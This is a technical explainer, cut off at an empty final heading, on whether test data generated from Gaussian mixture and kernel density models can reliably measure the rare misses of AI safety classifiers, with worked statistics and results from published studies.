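# Synthetic test data from fitted mixture and kernel models: what it can show about a safety classifier's rare misses

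## What is a fitted generator of test data, and what would it have to show?

A fitted generator is a probability model that is fitted to real, labelled examples and then sampled to produce new ones. The new examples also carry labels, so they can be used to test a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. A few hundred real examples can be used to generate a million new ones. That is attractive where real examples are hard to get, especially for safety classifiers, the filters that AI companies place around their models to catch attempts at misuse. A generated test set is useful for these classifiers only if it represents the rare and dangerous inputs accurately.

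### Safety classifiers and their two errors

A safety classifier reads a request to an AI model, or the model's reply, and decides whether to let it through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes smaller AI systems that screen requests to the company's Fable 5 model for dangerous biology. When one of them flags a request, the request goes to a different model with less biological capability.

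Many classifiers make this decision by computing a score for the input and flagging the input if the score exceeds a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A small model takes the internal activations of Google's Gemini as input and outputs a score, which is compared with a fixed threshold. A language model prompted to act as a judge can instead return the verdict directly.

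Either way there are two errors to count. The miss rate is the share of truly harmful inputs that the classifier passes as harmless, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Write y = 1 for a harmful input and f(x) = 1 for a flag, and they become

miss rate = P(f(x) = 0 | y = 1), false-alarm rate = P(f(x) = 1 | y = 0).

(Much of the literature calls these the false negative and false positive rates, and uses "recall" or "sensitivity" for one minus the miss rate.)

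Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. How much the miss rate changes depends on the harmful inputs in the test, as *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found for a filter called Jev. On AdvBench, a common collection of harmful prompts, Jev missed almost nothing over a wide range of thresholds, because it gave nearly all of the prompts very high scores. Its miss rate on a second collection of harmful prompts was much more sensitive to the threshold. A miss rate therefore depends on the classifier, the threshold and the population of harmful inputs.

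The base rate, the share of all inputs that are truly harmful, behaves differently. For a fixed classifier it affects neither of the two error rates. It does affect precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites with an accompanying benchmark, gives the relation, with R for recall, F for the false-alarm rate and r for the base rate:

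precision = R·r / (R·r + F·(1 − r)).

If a classifier has 93% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 48% of its flags are correct at a base rate of 1%, but only about 4% at a base rate of 0.05%. A base rate as low as 0.05% is plausible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. These estimates concern distress rather than misuse, but they give a sense of how rare sensitive inputs can be.

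A generated test set can be half harmful, or entirely harmful, and still give the right miss rate, as long as the mix within the harmful examples is right. OpenAI also tests on conversations it picks for their difficulty, and it warns that the error rates there do not represent average traffic.

### Why generate test data at all

Robnik-Šikonja (2014), in *Data generator based on RBF network*, lists the usual reasons for wanting artificial data. The events may be scarce, like rare diseases or faults in complex systems. The records may be confidential or expensive to obtain, or the class of interest may be a tiny part of the data, as in fraud detection. Harmful requests to an AI model plausibly meet all of these conditions. The messages are private, and if 0.05% of them are harmful, a company that samples its traffic at random has to label about two million to find a thousand harmful ones.

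In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) point out that the average over a small group of test cases is right in expectation but varies widely between samples, and that classifiers also tend to perform less consistently on small groups. If a classifier misses half of some group and the test set holds five cases from it, the measured miss rate has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. They propose training a generator on the real test set and drawing as many cases from the small group as the tester likes. They acknowledge that this adds no new information. Any gain comes from the generator applying patterns it has learned from the rest of the data, which helps if the small group follows those patterns.

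Most work on synthetic data has a different purpose. Bauer, Leznik and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Exploration of Synthetic Data Generation*, surveyed 417 generators and framed the whole field around a shortage of *training* data, which they put down to labelling costs and privacy. van Breugel and colleagues, a year earlier, called the use of synthetic data for testing and evaluation unexplored. (That is a little strong, since Robnik-Šikonja had already offered generated data for developing and testing algorithms.)

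Someone who trains a classifier on flawed generated data can still test it on real data, where the flaw may show up as poor performance. A generated test set is itself the measurement, so if the generator has left something out, the reported miss rate is wrong and no later step will correct it. Evidence that generated data make good training material is therefore weak evidence that they make a good test.

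### Two simple generators

Mixture models and kernel models are two of the oldest and most transparent generators. Both start from inputs already converted to numbers, so each example is a point in space.

If a thousand requests were plotted by length and share of technical words, the dots might form three clusters, one each for small talk, essay drafts and programming questions. A *Gaussian mixture* describes the density of the dots as three smooth hills. Each hill, or component, has a centre (its mean), a width and tilt (its covariance) and a mixing weight, which is its share of the data. The weights add up to one. To make a new dot, the program picks a hill at random according to the weights and then draws a point from it. One demonstration in the survey by Bauer and colleagues uses this method to generate convincing new images of handwritten digits.

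A *kernel density estimate* places an identical small bump on every real example and adds the bumps together. The height of the total is the estimated density, which is higher where examples lie close together than around a lone example. The shape of a single bump is the kernel, and its width is the bandwidth. Sampling means picking a real example at random and taking a short random step away from it. The new examples are near-copies of the old ones if the bandwidth is very narrow, and drift into places where no real example would be if it is very wide.

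With either a mixture or a kernel model, the tester can label the generated examples by fitting one model to the harmful examples and another to the harmless ones. Standard algorithms fit the mixture's components, and there are rules for choosing the kernel model's bandwidth.

### Where the rare cases are

Inputs can be rare in several ways, and a generator can handle one kind of rarity well and another badly. A tail case is an input that is rare in the data, and it can be rare because its whole class is, as with misuse if it makes up 1% of requests. This is the easiest kind to handle, because labels identify the examples in the class and the tester can generate more of them.

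A rare cluster inside a class is harder, since usually no label marks it. *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) defines a rare subclass as an underrepresented region of a class that is otherwise well represented. The best-documented examples come from medicine. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues had a radiologist sort 643 hip fractures by type, then re-examined a classifier that missed 1.9% of them. It missed 8.9% of the 81 cervical fractures and 10% of the 38 subtle ones. The cervical fractures were an eighth of the cases but about seven of the twelve misses.

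The chest X-ray example is more worrying. Four fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain in place, which means a doctor had found and treated them. On these treated cases, the classifier had an AUC of 0.94 (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing). On the untreated cases, which can be fatal, the AUC was 0.77.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) searched for such clusters automatically, using a version of the Gaussian mixture to sort images into groups rather than to generate new ones. In one group of skin-lesion images, with 721 benign and 17 malignant cases, the classifier was right only 5% of the time. Because so few cases were malignant, most of the errors must have been false alarms rather than misses. The result still shows that a classifier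 can fail almost completely on a group that makes up about 1% of its test images and that no one has labelled.

The two sorts of rarity are connected. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) recounts an argument by Jo and Japkowicz that small classes cause problems because they break up into small clusters, which are harder to learn than large ones. If they are right, we should expect a class as rare as misuse to break up into tiny clusters.

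A tail case can also have an extreme value on a single feature. In *PhreshPhish*, the median phishing address is 39 characters long, three quarters are no longer than 58 characters, and the longest has 25,523. No mixture component fitted to the bulk of those addresses would produce one nearly that long.

Some inputs are of a kind that the data do not contain at all, such as a new style of attack or what Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call previously unseen pathologies. Strictly speaking, these lie beyond the tail, because a model cannot estimate their frequency from the data. A generator can produce one by chance, but the fit cannot be used to determine how often it should do so or what label the input should have.

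### A running example

An invented case makes all this easier to follow. A company has 10,000 labelled requests, each described by ten numerical features. Of these, 100 are misuse, so the base rate is 1%. Five of the 100 form a small cluster of their own, say an unusual way of disguising the request, and the classifier misses every request of that type. It misses 2% of the remaining misuse. The true miss rate is then

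0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%.

A test set without the cluster gives a miss rate of 2%, so the company believes its filter is more than three times as good as it is.

Suppose a generator supplies the misuse examples and places a share w of them in the cluster. If the classifier treats generated requests as it treats real ones, the expected miss rate is 2% + 98% × w. With w at 5%, this gives the correct answer, 6.9%. With w at 1% it gives about 3%, and with w at 10% it gives 11.8%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on w, which the generator has to learn from five examples. The generator must also put those examples in the right place, because the classifier may catch points that land somewhat nearer to ordinary misuse.

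The example is deliberately easy for the generators. Its ten numerical features form a table, and researchers have done most of their experiments on tables, whereas real misuse requests are text. Any conclusion about safety classifiers that goes beyond those experiments rests on argument.

### What it means to certify

From here on, to certify a classifier means to show, at a stated confidence, that its miss rate on a defined population of inputs is below a stated number. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) define this precisely in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*. They choose a limit α for the miss rate and a tolerated failure probability δ, and they require a procedure that keeps the true miss rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the random draw of the sample, so if many teams repeated the procedure on fresh samples,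 at most a fraction δ would end up with a classifier over the limit. The guarantee's one assumption about the data is that the harmful examples are independent draws from the population of harmful inputs that the claim is about.

The result depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose the company in the example tests on 100 real misuse requests, none of them from the cluster, and counts two misses. The Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact bound for a proportion, which Jawad and colleagues use, puts the miss rate below 6.2% at 95% confidence. This is valid for misuse outside the cluster but false for all misuse, where the true rate is 6.9%. If the company instead draws 10,000 misuse examples from a generator that has lost the cluster, and counts 200 misses, the bound tightens to about 2.2%. The extra examples reduce the sampling uncertainty but not the generator's error, so the company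 becomes more confident in a figure that is further from the true rate.

Even a valid certificate covers only an average. The company could correctly certify a miss rate below 10% for all misuse while its classifier missed every request in the cluster. To claim anything about the cluster itself, the company would have to define the cluster as the population, and it has only five real examples from that population.

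## How do Gaussian-mixture and kernel generators make new labelled data?

Both generators fit a density to labelled examples and then draw new examples from it. Drawing takes a few lines of code, and nearly all the choices that matter come in the fitting.

### Fitting a Gaussian mixture

For inputs with d numerical features, a mixture of K components has the density

p(x) = a₁ N(x; m₁, S₁) + … + a_K N(x; m_K, S_K),

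where a_k is the mixing weight of component k, m_k is its mean and S_k its covariance. N stands for the normal density,

N(x; m, S) = exp(−½ (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)) / √((2π)^d |S|).

The exponent is a squared distance from the centre, scaled by the component's spread, so the density falls slowly in the directions where the component is wide. The covariance S is a d × d table with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariances between pairs of features elsewhere. In the running example, with ten features, each component has 10 numbers for its mean and 55 for its covariance. Setting everything off the diagonal to zero (a *diagonal* covariance) cuts the 65 numbers to 20. The component can then be wider in one feature than in another, but it cannot tilt relative to the feature axes, so the features vary independently within it.

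Fitting the mixture means finding the weights, means and covariances that make the real data most probable. We could compute each component's mean and covariance directly if we knew which examples came from it, but we need to know the components to work out which one each example probably came from. Expectation-maximisation, the standard algorithm, starts from a guess at the components, then alternates between estimating which component each example came from and recomputing the components from those estimates.

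In the expectation step, the program divides each example xᵢ among the components according to how well each accounts for it:

q_ik = a_k N(xᵢ; m_k, S_k) / Σⱼ aⱼ N(xᵢ; mⱼ, Sⱼ).

The shares of one example add up to one. In the maximisation step, the program recomputes each component as if it owned those fractions of examples. With n_k = Σᵢ q_ik for the total that component k receives,

a_k = n_k / n, m_k = Σᵢ q_ik xᵢ / n_k, S_k = Σᵢ q_ik (xᵢ − m_k)(xᵢ − m_k)ᵀ / n_k.

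These are the ordinary formulas for a proportion, a mean and a covariance, with fractional counts. The program then repeats from the expectation step until the estimates stop changing.

One round can be worked by hand on five values of a single feature: 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9. Two components start with equal weight, centred on 2 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 2. The left component gets 82% of the value 4 and the right one gets 18%, while the other four values go almost entirely to the nearer component. Recomputing from these shares moves the left mean from 2 to 2.6 and leaves the right one at 8.0. The left weight rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and the standard deviations shrink to 1.3 and 1.5. The shares also depend on the weights. If the left component had started with 90% of the weight, it would have received 98% of the value 4.

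The algorithm never makes the data less probable from one round to the next, but it may stop at a local maximum. Bauer and colleagues give the usual remedy, which is to run it from several random starts. The solution can also degenerate if a component centred exactly on one example shrinks towards zero width, because the computed probability of the data then grows without limit. Software usually prevents this by adding a small constant to the variances.

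### Choosing the number of components

Expectation-maximisation needs K in advance, and the probability of the data is no guide to it, because the best fit with an extra component is never worse. Modellers therefore use a score that charges for every fitted number. If L is the probability density that the fitted model gives to the data (its likelihood) and P is the count of fitted numbers, the two common scores are

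AIC = 2P − 2 ln L and BIC = P ln n − 2 ln L.

The modeller fits models with a range of values for K and keeps the one with the lowest score. The demonstration with handwritten digits in the survey by Bauer and colleagues follows this procedure.

The penalty for adding a component can be large. In the running example, each new component adds 66 parameters, including its weight. For a mixture fitted to the 100 misuse requests, the addition improves AIC only if ln L rises by more than 66, and BIC only if it rises by more than 152. With diagonal covariances, these thresholds are 21 and 48. The choice of score and covariance can therefore determine how many clusters the generator has.

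### Drawing points that already have a label

To draw from a fitted mixture, the program picks component k with probability a_k. It then draws d independent standard normal numbers, z, and returns

x = m_k + Az, where A is a matrix with AAᵀ = S_k.

Multiplying by A stretches and tilts a round cloud into the shape of the component, since Az has covariance AAᵀ. Of the several ways to find such a matrix, Robnik-Šikonja uses an eigenvalue decomposition because it is numerically more stable. At this stage the program needs only the weights, means and covariances, and no longer the real examples.

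These draws have no labels. To produce labelled data, the tester fits a separate mixture to each class, which factors the joint density as p(x, y) = P(y) p(x | y). The program first picks a label with probability P(y), which the tester sets, then draws a point from that label's mixture.

The label then records which mixture produced the point, and no one checks the point itself. Where the two classes overlap, the misuse mixture will sometimes produce a point that looks just like an ordinary request but is still labelled misuse. That is correct if the real classes overlap in the same way. But if the misuse mixture is too wide, the test set will contain harmless points labelled as misuse, and a classifier that correctly passes them will appear to have missed misuse.

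The alternative is to generate the points first and have another model label them. The manual for Robnik-Šikonja's software, *Generator of Semi-Artificial Data* (2021), describes a function that can use a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to relabel data from a second generator in the package. This may be reasonable for training data, but in a test set the measured miss rate then partly reflects how often the classifier disagrees with the labelling model, and it leaves out any misses that both models make.

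### Kernel density estimates and their bandwidth

With round Gaussian bumps of width h, the kernel density estimate from n examples is

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(x; xᵢ, h²I),

where I is the identity matrix, so that every bump has the same width in every direction. This is a Gaussian mixture too. It has n components with weights of 1/n, their means are the real examples, and they all have the same covariance. The recipe for sampling carries over: picking a component means picking a real example xᵢ, each with probability 1/n, and drawing from it means returning

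x = xᵢ + hz,

with z again a vector of standard normal numbers. Given the choice of xᵢ, the new point has density N(x; xᵢ, h²I), and averaging over the n equally likely choices gives exactly p̂(x).

The kernel generator has to keep all the real examples, which matters if they are private messages. The generated data are always more spread out than the real data, because the noise adds h² to each feature's variance.

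The only remaining choice is h, which is usually set to minimise the expected squared gap between the estimated and the true density. Widening the bumps blurs the true shape, which adds an error that grows like h⁴, but it reduces the error due to which examples happened to be sampled, which is proportional to 1/(n·h^d). The sum of the two errors is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)). Choosing h by maximising the likelihood does not work, because each example is the centre of its own bump, so the likelihood grows without limit as the bumps narrow.

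The constant in front depends on the true density, which nobody knows. Silverman's rule of thumb fills it in by supposing that the data are normally distributed. In the multivariate form that Robnik-Šikonja uses, the bandwidth for feature j is

hⱼ = (4 / (d + 2))^(1/(d+4)) · n^(−1/(d+4)) · sⱼ,

where sⱼ is the standard deviation of that feature.

For 100 examples and one feature, the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.42 standard deviations, which raises the variance of the generated data by about 18%. For the 100 misuse requests with their ten features, it gives 0.67 standard deviations, which raises the variance by 44%. Noise of that size in all ten features moves an example by about 2.1 standard deviations. If the features are independent, two unrelated requests are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so the noise moves an example nearly half that distance. Adding examples reduces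 the bandwidth very slowly. Halving it takes 32 times as many examples with one feature and 16,384 times as many with ten.

The normal assumption adds to the problem when the data form several clusters. The standard deviation sⱼ then includes the gaps between clusters, so the rule makes the bumps too wide for any one cluster. Robnik-Šikonja, citing earlier work, describes kernel density methods as intended for up to about six variables. This limit is a rough guide, but the arithmetic above is consistent with it.

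### ROSE, a kernel generator for rare classes

Menardi and Torelli (2010), in *Training and assessing classification rules with unbalanced data*, applied kernel sampling to problems in which one of two classes is rare. They worried that a classifier trained on such data tends to ignore the rare class, and that a tester has too few rare examples to measure how badly it does so. Their method, ROSE (Random Over-Sampling Examples), is a smoothed bootstrap. It redraws the real examples at random, with repeats, as an ordinary bootstrap does, and then adds noise to each draw.

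*ROSE* (Lunardon, Menardi and Torelli, 2014) describes the software. To make each new example, the program picks a class with a probability set by the user, picks a real example of that class at random, and draws a new point from a kernel centred on it. By the argument above, this amounts to sampling from a separate kernel density estimate for each class. Setting the class probability to one half gives a balanced data set, whatever the real base rate.

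Each class has its own bandwidths, which are the best ones for large samples if the class is normally distributed. In the running example, the formula above would give bandwidths of 0.48 standard deviations for the 9,900 harmless requests and 0.67 for the 100 misuse requests, so the rarer class is smoothed more. Users can scale the bandwidths for each class in the software. Lunardon and colleagues call shrinking them a cautious choice if wide neighbourhoods might blur the boundary between the classes. At a bandwidth of zero, the method only repeats real examples.

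Their demonstration uses simulated data with two features, 980 common points and 20 rare ones. A decision tree trained on these data caught only 20% of the rare points in a fresh test set of 250, and its AUC was 0.60. Trained on a balanced ROSE sample, the same kind of tree reached 0.989, against 0.798 after plain repetition of the rare points. (At a base rate of about 2%, that test set holds only about five rare points, so all of these figures are rough.)

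For the assessment of classifiers, ROSE offers three procedures:

- In the holdout version, the program trains the classifier on a generated sample and tests it on the original data.
- The bootstrap version repeats this with many generated samples and reports the distribution of results.
- The cross-validation version sets aside a few real examples, generates a training sample from the rest, tests on the examples it set aside, and works through the whole data set in this way.

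On the demonstration data, the holdout, bootstrap and cross-validation versions gave AUCs of 0.985, 0.982 (the mean of 50 repetitions) and 0.973. Lunardon and colleagues report from a larger simulation study that the holdout and bootstrap versions tend to overestimate accuracy, probably because each generated training point lies close to a real example on which the classifier is later tested. Cross-validation avoids this by setting the test examples aside before generating any data. Lunardon and colleagues still prefer the holdout and bootstrap versions to an ordinary holdout test, because their estimates vary less and have a lower mean squared error overall.

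All three procedures use the generated points only for training and score the classifier on real data. ROSE is therefore a weaker precedent for generated test sets than its description as an assessment tool suggests. A tester could draw a test set from the same densities, but the simulation study does not show how accurate the resulting miss rate would be.

### Robnik-Šikonja's generator

Robnik-Šikonja wanted a generator that could handle many features, both categorical and numerical, and built it from a classifier. A radial-basis-function network divides the space into local regions, each containing examples of one class. A Gaussian may describe such a region well even if the whole data set is far from Gaussian. The 2014 text describes the method, and the journal version, *Data Generators for Learning Systems Based on RBF Networks* (2016), uses the same construction.

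The network requires numeric data with no gaps, so the program fills in missing values with the feature's median or its most common category. By default, it replaces a categorical feature such as colour with one yes/no feature for each colour, because numbering red, green and blue as 1, 2 and 3 would put red closer to green than to blue for no reason. The program then rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, so that no feature dominates the distances merely because of its units, and stores the original minimum and range for later.

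**Placing the units.** The network consists of Gaussian units, each with a centre t, a width σ and a class. A unit responds to an input x with the activation

exp(−‖x − t‖² / σ²),

which is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. The training algorithm comes from Berthold and Diamond, in *Boosting the Performance of RBF Networks with Dynamic Decay Adjustment*. It takes the examples one at a time and asks whether a unit of the example's own class already responds to it with at least 0.4. If so, the example counts towards that unit. If not, the program creates a new unit, centred on the example, and makes it as wide as it can while keeping its activation below 0.2 at the centres of units of other classes. In either case it also narrows any existing unit of another class that responds to the example with 0.2 or more. It goes through the data repeatedly until nothing changes, which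 took fewer than six passes on all of Berthold and Diamond's problems.

The two thresholds leave a margin between the classes. Suppose a unit's width is set by an example of another class at distance D, where its activation has just reached 0.2. Its activation is then 0.4 at a distance of about 0.75·D, so it covers examples of its own class up to three quarters of the way to the opposing one. Regions where the classes are far apart need only a few wide units, and a contested border needs many narrow ones. (Berthold and Diamond set the lower threshold at 0.1 and noticed no strong dependence on either value.)

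The number of units therefore depends on how intermixed the classes are rather than on an information criterion. The program created 31 units for the Iris data, which covers 150 flowers of three species. For one set of 1,000 credit records it created 845, which is close to a kernel density estimate, which places a kernel on every example.

**Dropping small units.** The program next assigns each example to the unit that responds to it most strongly. After successful training, this unit always belongs to the example's class, because at least one unit of that class has an activation of at least 0.4 and all units of other classes stay below 0.2. A unit's weight is the number of examples assigned to it, and the program drops units whose weight is below a minimum that the user sets. Robnik-Šikonja does this to prevent overfitting, in which the generator reproduces individual examples instead of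 the pattern behind them.

The default minimum of one example should remove no units. Each unit is centred on a real example, where its activation is at its maximum of 1, so it captures at least that example. The minimum has an effect only when the user raises it to two or more.

Training narrows the units to keep the classes apart. Sampling at those widths would produce near-copies of the centres, so the program replaces them with new widths, computed separately for each feature from the examples that each unit captured. This resembles a maximisation step in which every example belongs wholly to one component. One difference is that each centre stays on the example where training put it, even if the captured examples lie mostly to one side.

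The covariance is diagonal, which leaves fewer quantities to estimate when a unit has only a few examples. It also means that the generated features vary independently within a unit. Robnik-Šikonja writes that the method preserves dependencies between features, but it can do so only through how the units are arranged. For example, if long requests tend to be technical, the generator can reproduce this by having one unit for long technical requests and another for short plain ones.

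A unit that captured a single example has no spread and would produce exact copies of it, so the program replaces a zero spread with a default of 0.05 on the rescaled features. The user can also set the widths by Silverman's rule, applied within each unit, but Robnik-Šikonja found that this worked poorly with more than four features.

The user chooses how many new examples to generate and their class mix, which defaults to the mix in the real data. The program divides each class's examples among its units in proportion to their weights. If the misuse class has three units with 60, 30 and 10 captured requests, and the user asks for 500 misuse examples, the program generates 300, 150 and 50 from them, respectively. It draws each example from a normal distribution around the unit's centre and labels it with the unit's class.

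A normal distribution has no limits, so some draws will have impossible values, such as a negative length. The program rejects draws outside the range from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 stand for the smallest and largest values in the real data, and draws replacements to fill the quota. It also rounds categories to ones that exist, then converts everything back to the original units. As a result, no generated feature can fall outside the range of the real data.

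Robnik-Šikonja also tested the method on artificial data with a known distribution. The data formed three round clouds of 500 points each, one per class, centred on (−5, −5), (0, 0) and (5, 5). Three components would describe these data almost perfectly, but the program created eight units because it was trained to find boundaries between classes and did not find the exact centres. The generated clouds resemble the originals, and the mean of the second feature moves only from 0.02 to −0.18, but its upper quartile falls from 4.26 to 3.42.

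## How is generated data checked against real data, and how well does it do?

Comparing a few means and quartiles is enough for three clouds in two dimensions, but not for a real table with dozens of columns. Robnik-Šikonja therefore assembled a fuller set of checks, and later studies mostly use similar ones. Some measure statistical similarity, which is agreement in means, spreads, distributions or clusters. Others measure predictive similarity, which is agreement in how well classifiers perform when trained or tested on real and on generated data.

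### Comparing one feature at a time

Each numerical feature is again rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The program then subtracts the feature's mean in one data set from its mean in the other, and does the same for the standard deviation, the skewness (how lopsided the values are) and the kurtosis (which is large when the tails are heavy). The 2014 text averages these differences over all features, keeping their signs, so a mean that is too high for one feature can cancel one that is too low for another. The 2016 journal version avoids this by taking the median of the absolute differences.

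Two features can have the same mean and standard deviation but very different shapes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution. Write F₁(x) for the share of real examples with a value of at most x, and F₂(x) for the same share among the generated ones. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

If 60% of real requests and 50% of generated ones have at most 200 characters, D is at least 0.10. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 0.06 with 1,000 examples on each side and about 0.19 with 100, so a D of 0.10 would be significant with the larger samples but not with the smaller ones.

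For categorical features, Robnik-Šikonja uses the Hellinger distance. If the categories have shares p₁, …, p_k in the real data and q₁, …, q_k in the generated data, it is

H = √( ½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ),

which is 0 for identical shares and 1 if the two data sets have no category in common. A feature that is split 50/50 in the real data and 60/40 in the generated data has a distance of 0.07. Losing a category that holds 1% of the real data also gives 0.07, because the square roots magnify differences between small shares.

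None of these checks measures how features relate to each other. If we shuffled each column of a real table separately, the means, spreads and distributions would still match the original exactly, but the rows would be nonsense.

### Comparing clusters

Comparing clusters uses all the features at once. The program clusters the real and generated data separately, without the class labels, and finds each cluster's medoid, the member most similar on average to the others. It then pools all the examples and groups them first by nearest real medoid, then by nearest generated medoid. If the generator has reproduced the clusters, the two groupings should largely agree.

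The Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs of examples on which the sortings agree, either because both put the pair together or because both separate it. Even random sortings agree on many pairs, so the adjusted Rand index corrects for luck:

ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (max RI − E[RI]),

where E[RI] is the value to expect from random sortings with clusters of the same sizes. An ARI of 1 means perfect agreement, and random sortings average 0. Suppose one sorting divides five examples into {a, b, c} and {d, e}, and the other into {a, b} and {c, d, e}. They agree on six of the ten pairs, which gives a Rand index of 0.6 but an ARI of only 0.17.

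### Training and testing both ways

The predictive check combines two training sets with two test sets:

| | Tested on real data | Tested on generated data |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on real data** | The baseline | Does a classifier get the same score as on real data? |
| **Trained on generated data** | Can generated data replace real data for training? | Are the generated classes easier or harder to separate? |

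To fill in the table, the program splits each data set into random halves and trains a model on each half. It tests each model on the other half of its own data set and on all of the other data set, then averages the results over five repetitions.

Most studies report the bottom-left cell, often called "train on synthetic, test on real". Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2025), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation*, call it the most common protocol for judging whether generated data are useful. For a generated test set, the important comparison is between the two cells in the top row, because the classifier already exists and only the test data change. Robnik-Šikonja interprets a higher score in the top-right cell than in the top-left one as a sign that the generator is too simple. *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation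 of Adversarial Learning* (2026) reports both "train on synthetic, test on real" and the reverse.

### Later checks

That study also checks the data more directly by mixing real and generated examples and training a classifier to tell them apart. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, so it has found no difference it can use. In the network-attack study, PATE-CTGAN was the only generator whose data a random forest could easily recognise.

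This check is much harder to pass than a comparison of single columns. In *Tabular Data Generation Models* (2024), all the generators scored around 0.96 for column-wise similarity, close to the 0.99 of a plain copy of the training data. But the classifier's median score for telling real from generated data was about 0.65 for two diffusion models (which turn noise into examples step by step) and about 0.82 for CTGAN and TVAE, two widely used neural generators. A plain copy does better on this check than any of the generators, so a good score may also mean that a generator has memorised the training data.

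Precision and recall measure two different kinds of error. Precision is the share of generated examples that lie where real examples lie, and recall is the share of real examples that lie where generated examples lie. A generator that produces only the most typical requests has high precision and low recall. Stoian and colleagues list several refined versions and treat recall as a measure of diversity, meaning whether the generator has left out part of the real data. Recall is more relevant to a lost cluster, but losing a cluster lowers it only by roughly that cluster's share of the data.

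Generated data can do well on the usual checks and still break the relations between features. *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) illustrates this with a table of masses, distances and gravitational forces for two balls. SMOTE, which creates new examples by interpolating between neighbouring real ones, outperformed the other generators on the standard predictive check, yet its data violated most of the physical laws connecting the columns. The check did not reveal this because it only measures how well the features predict one chosen target. Jiang and colleagues propose predicting each column from all the others.

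Much of this newer work concerns neural generators, although some comparisons still include a Gaussian mixture, as *FEST* (2025) does.

### Results on 51 data sets

Robnik-Šikonja ran the statistical, cluster and predictive checks on 51 public data sets with 50 to 1,000 examples each. The generator was the radial-basis-function network from the previous section, and the classifiers were random forests. For each data set, the generator produced as many examples as the original had, in the same class proportions.

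In the main tables, the 2014 version of the study uses numbered categories, while the journal version uses the yes/no encoding and replaces zero spreads with 0.05. The figures below are from the journal version unless I say otherwise.

The generated data matched the real data well in means and spreads. The median difference in means was less than a tenth of the range in 37 of the 39 data sets with numerical features, and the median difference in standard deviations was that small in all 39. Kurtosis matched far less reliably, with median differences from 0.02 to almost 64. On the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the real and generated data differed significantly in more than half of the numerical features in 28 of the 39 data sets, and in every numerical feature in 15 of them.

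The adjusted Rand index ranged from 0.05 to 0.97, but a low value does not necessarily mean that the generator did badly. For the monks-1 data set, 96% of the generated examples were exact copies of real ones, yet the index was only 0.06. Data without clear clusters can probably be divided in many equally good ways, so a tiny change would be enough to produce a different division.

The checks also disagree with each other. On vowel-context, which has 990 examples and ten numerical features, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant difference in any feature, yet a forest trained on real data scored 88% on real data and only 77% on generated data. The spectrometer data had the highest Rand index, but training on generated data instead of real data cut accuracy from 49% to 38%.

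Two rows show how differently the predictive check can turn out (accuracy in %):

| Data set | Real → real | Real → generated | Generated → real | Generated → generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer-wisconsin | 96 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| promoters | 88 | 98 | 50 | 100 |

The left side of each arrow is the training data and the right side is the test data.

In the first row, all four scores are within two points and the Rand index is 0.97. But the forest gets 4% of the real examples wrong and only 2% of the generated ones, so someone who tested it only on generated data would report about half the true error rate. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also rejected all nine features, possibly because the real values are whole-number scores from 1 to 10, while the generator draws from continuous distributions.

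The promoters dataset contains 106 short DNA sequences, and the generator needed 101 units to describe them. The forest trained on real data misclassifies 12% of real sequences but only 2% of generated ones, so the generated test understates its error rate by a factor of six. The forest trained on generated data separates the generated classes perfectly but does no better than chance on real sequences, so it must have learned some difference between the generated classes that does not exist between the real ones.

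In the 2014 text, models trained on real data scored higher on generated data than on real data in 41 of the 51 data sets. The journal version's table shows 36 higher, 12 lower and 3 equal. (The accompanying prose gives 22, 20 and 9, probably by mistake, since those are the counts for another comparison in the same table.) Robnik-Šikonja takes the higher scores as a sign that the generated data have lost some of the real data's complexity. When generated data are used as a test set, higher scores make the classifier look better than it is. In the journal version, the median gap between the two scores, in either direction, was five points, and the gap was ten points or more in 15 data sets.

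When used for training, the generated data did at least as well as the real data on a little over half of the data sets. The 2014 text lists 25 wins, 26 losses and one tie, which add up to 52. A recount from its rounded table gives 20 wins, 23 losses and 8 ties, and the journal version has 20 wins, 22 losses and 9 ties, both of which add up to 51.

Robnik-Šikonja also tried to predict when the generator would work. Of nine candidate factors, the accuracy lost by training on generated data correlated most strongly (0.45) with how far the network's own accuracy as a classifier fell below a random forest's. This makes sense, since a network that cannot separate the classes has probably not captured their structure. The correlation was too weak for a useful forecast, and Robnik-Šikonja advises users to run the checks on their own data.

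### Copies and settings

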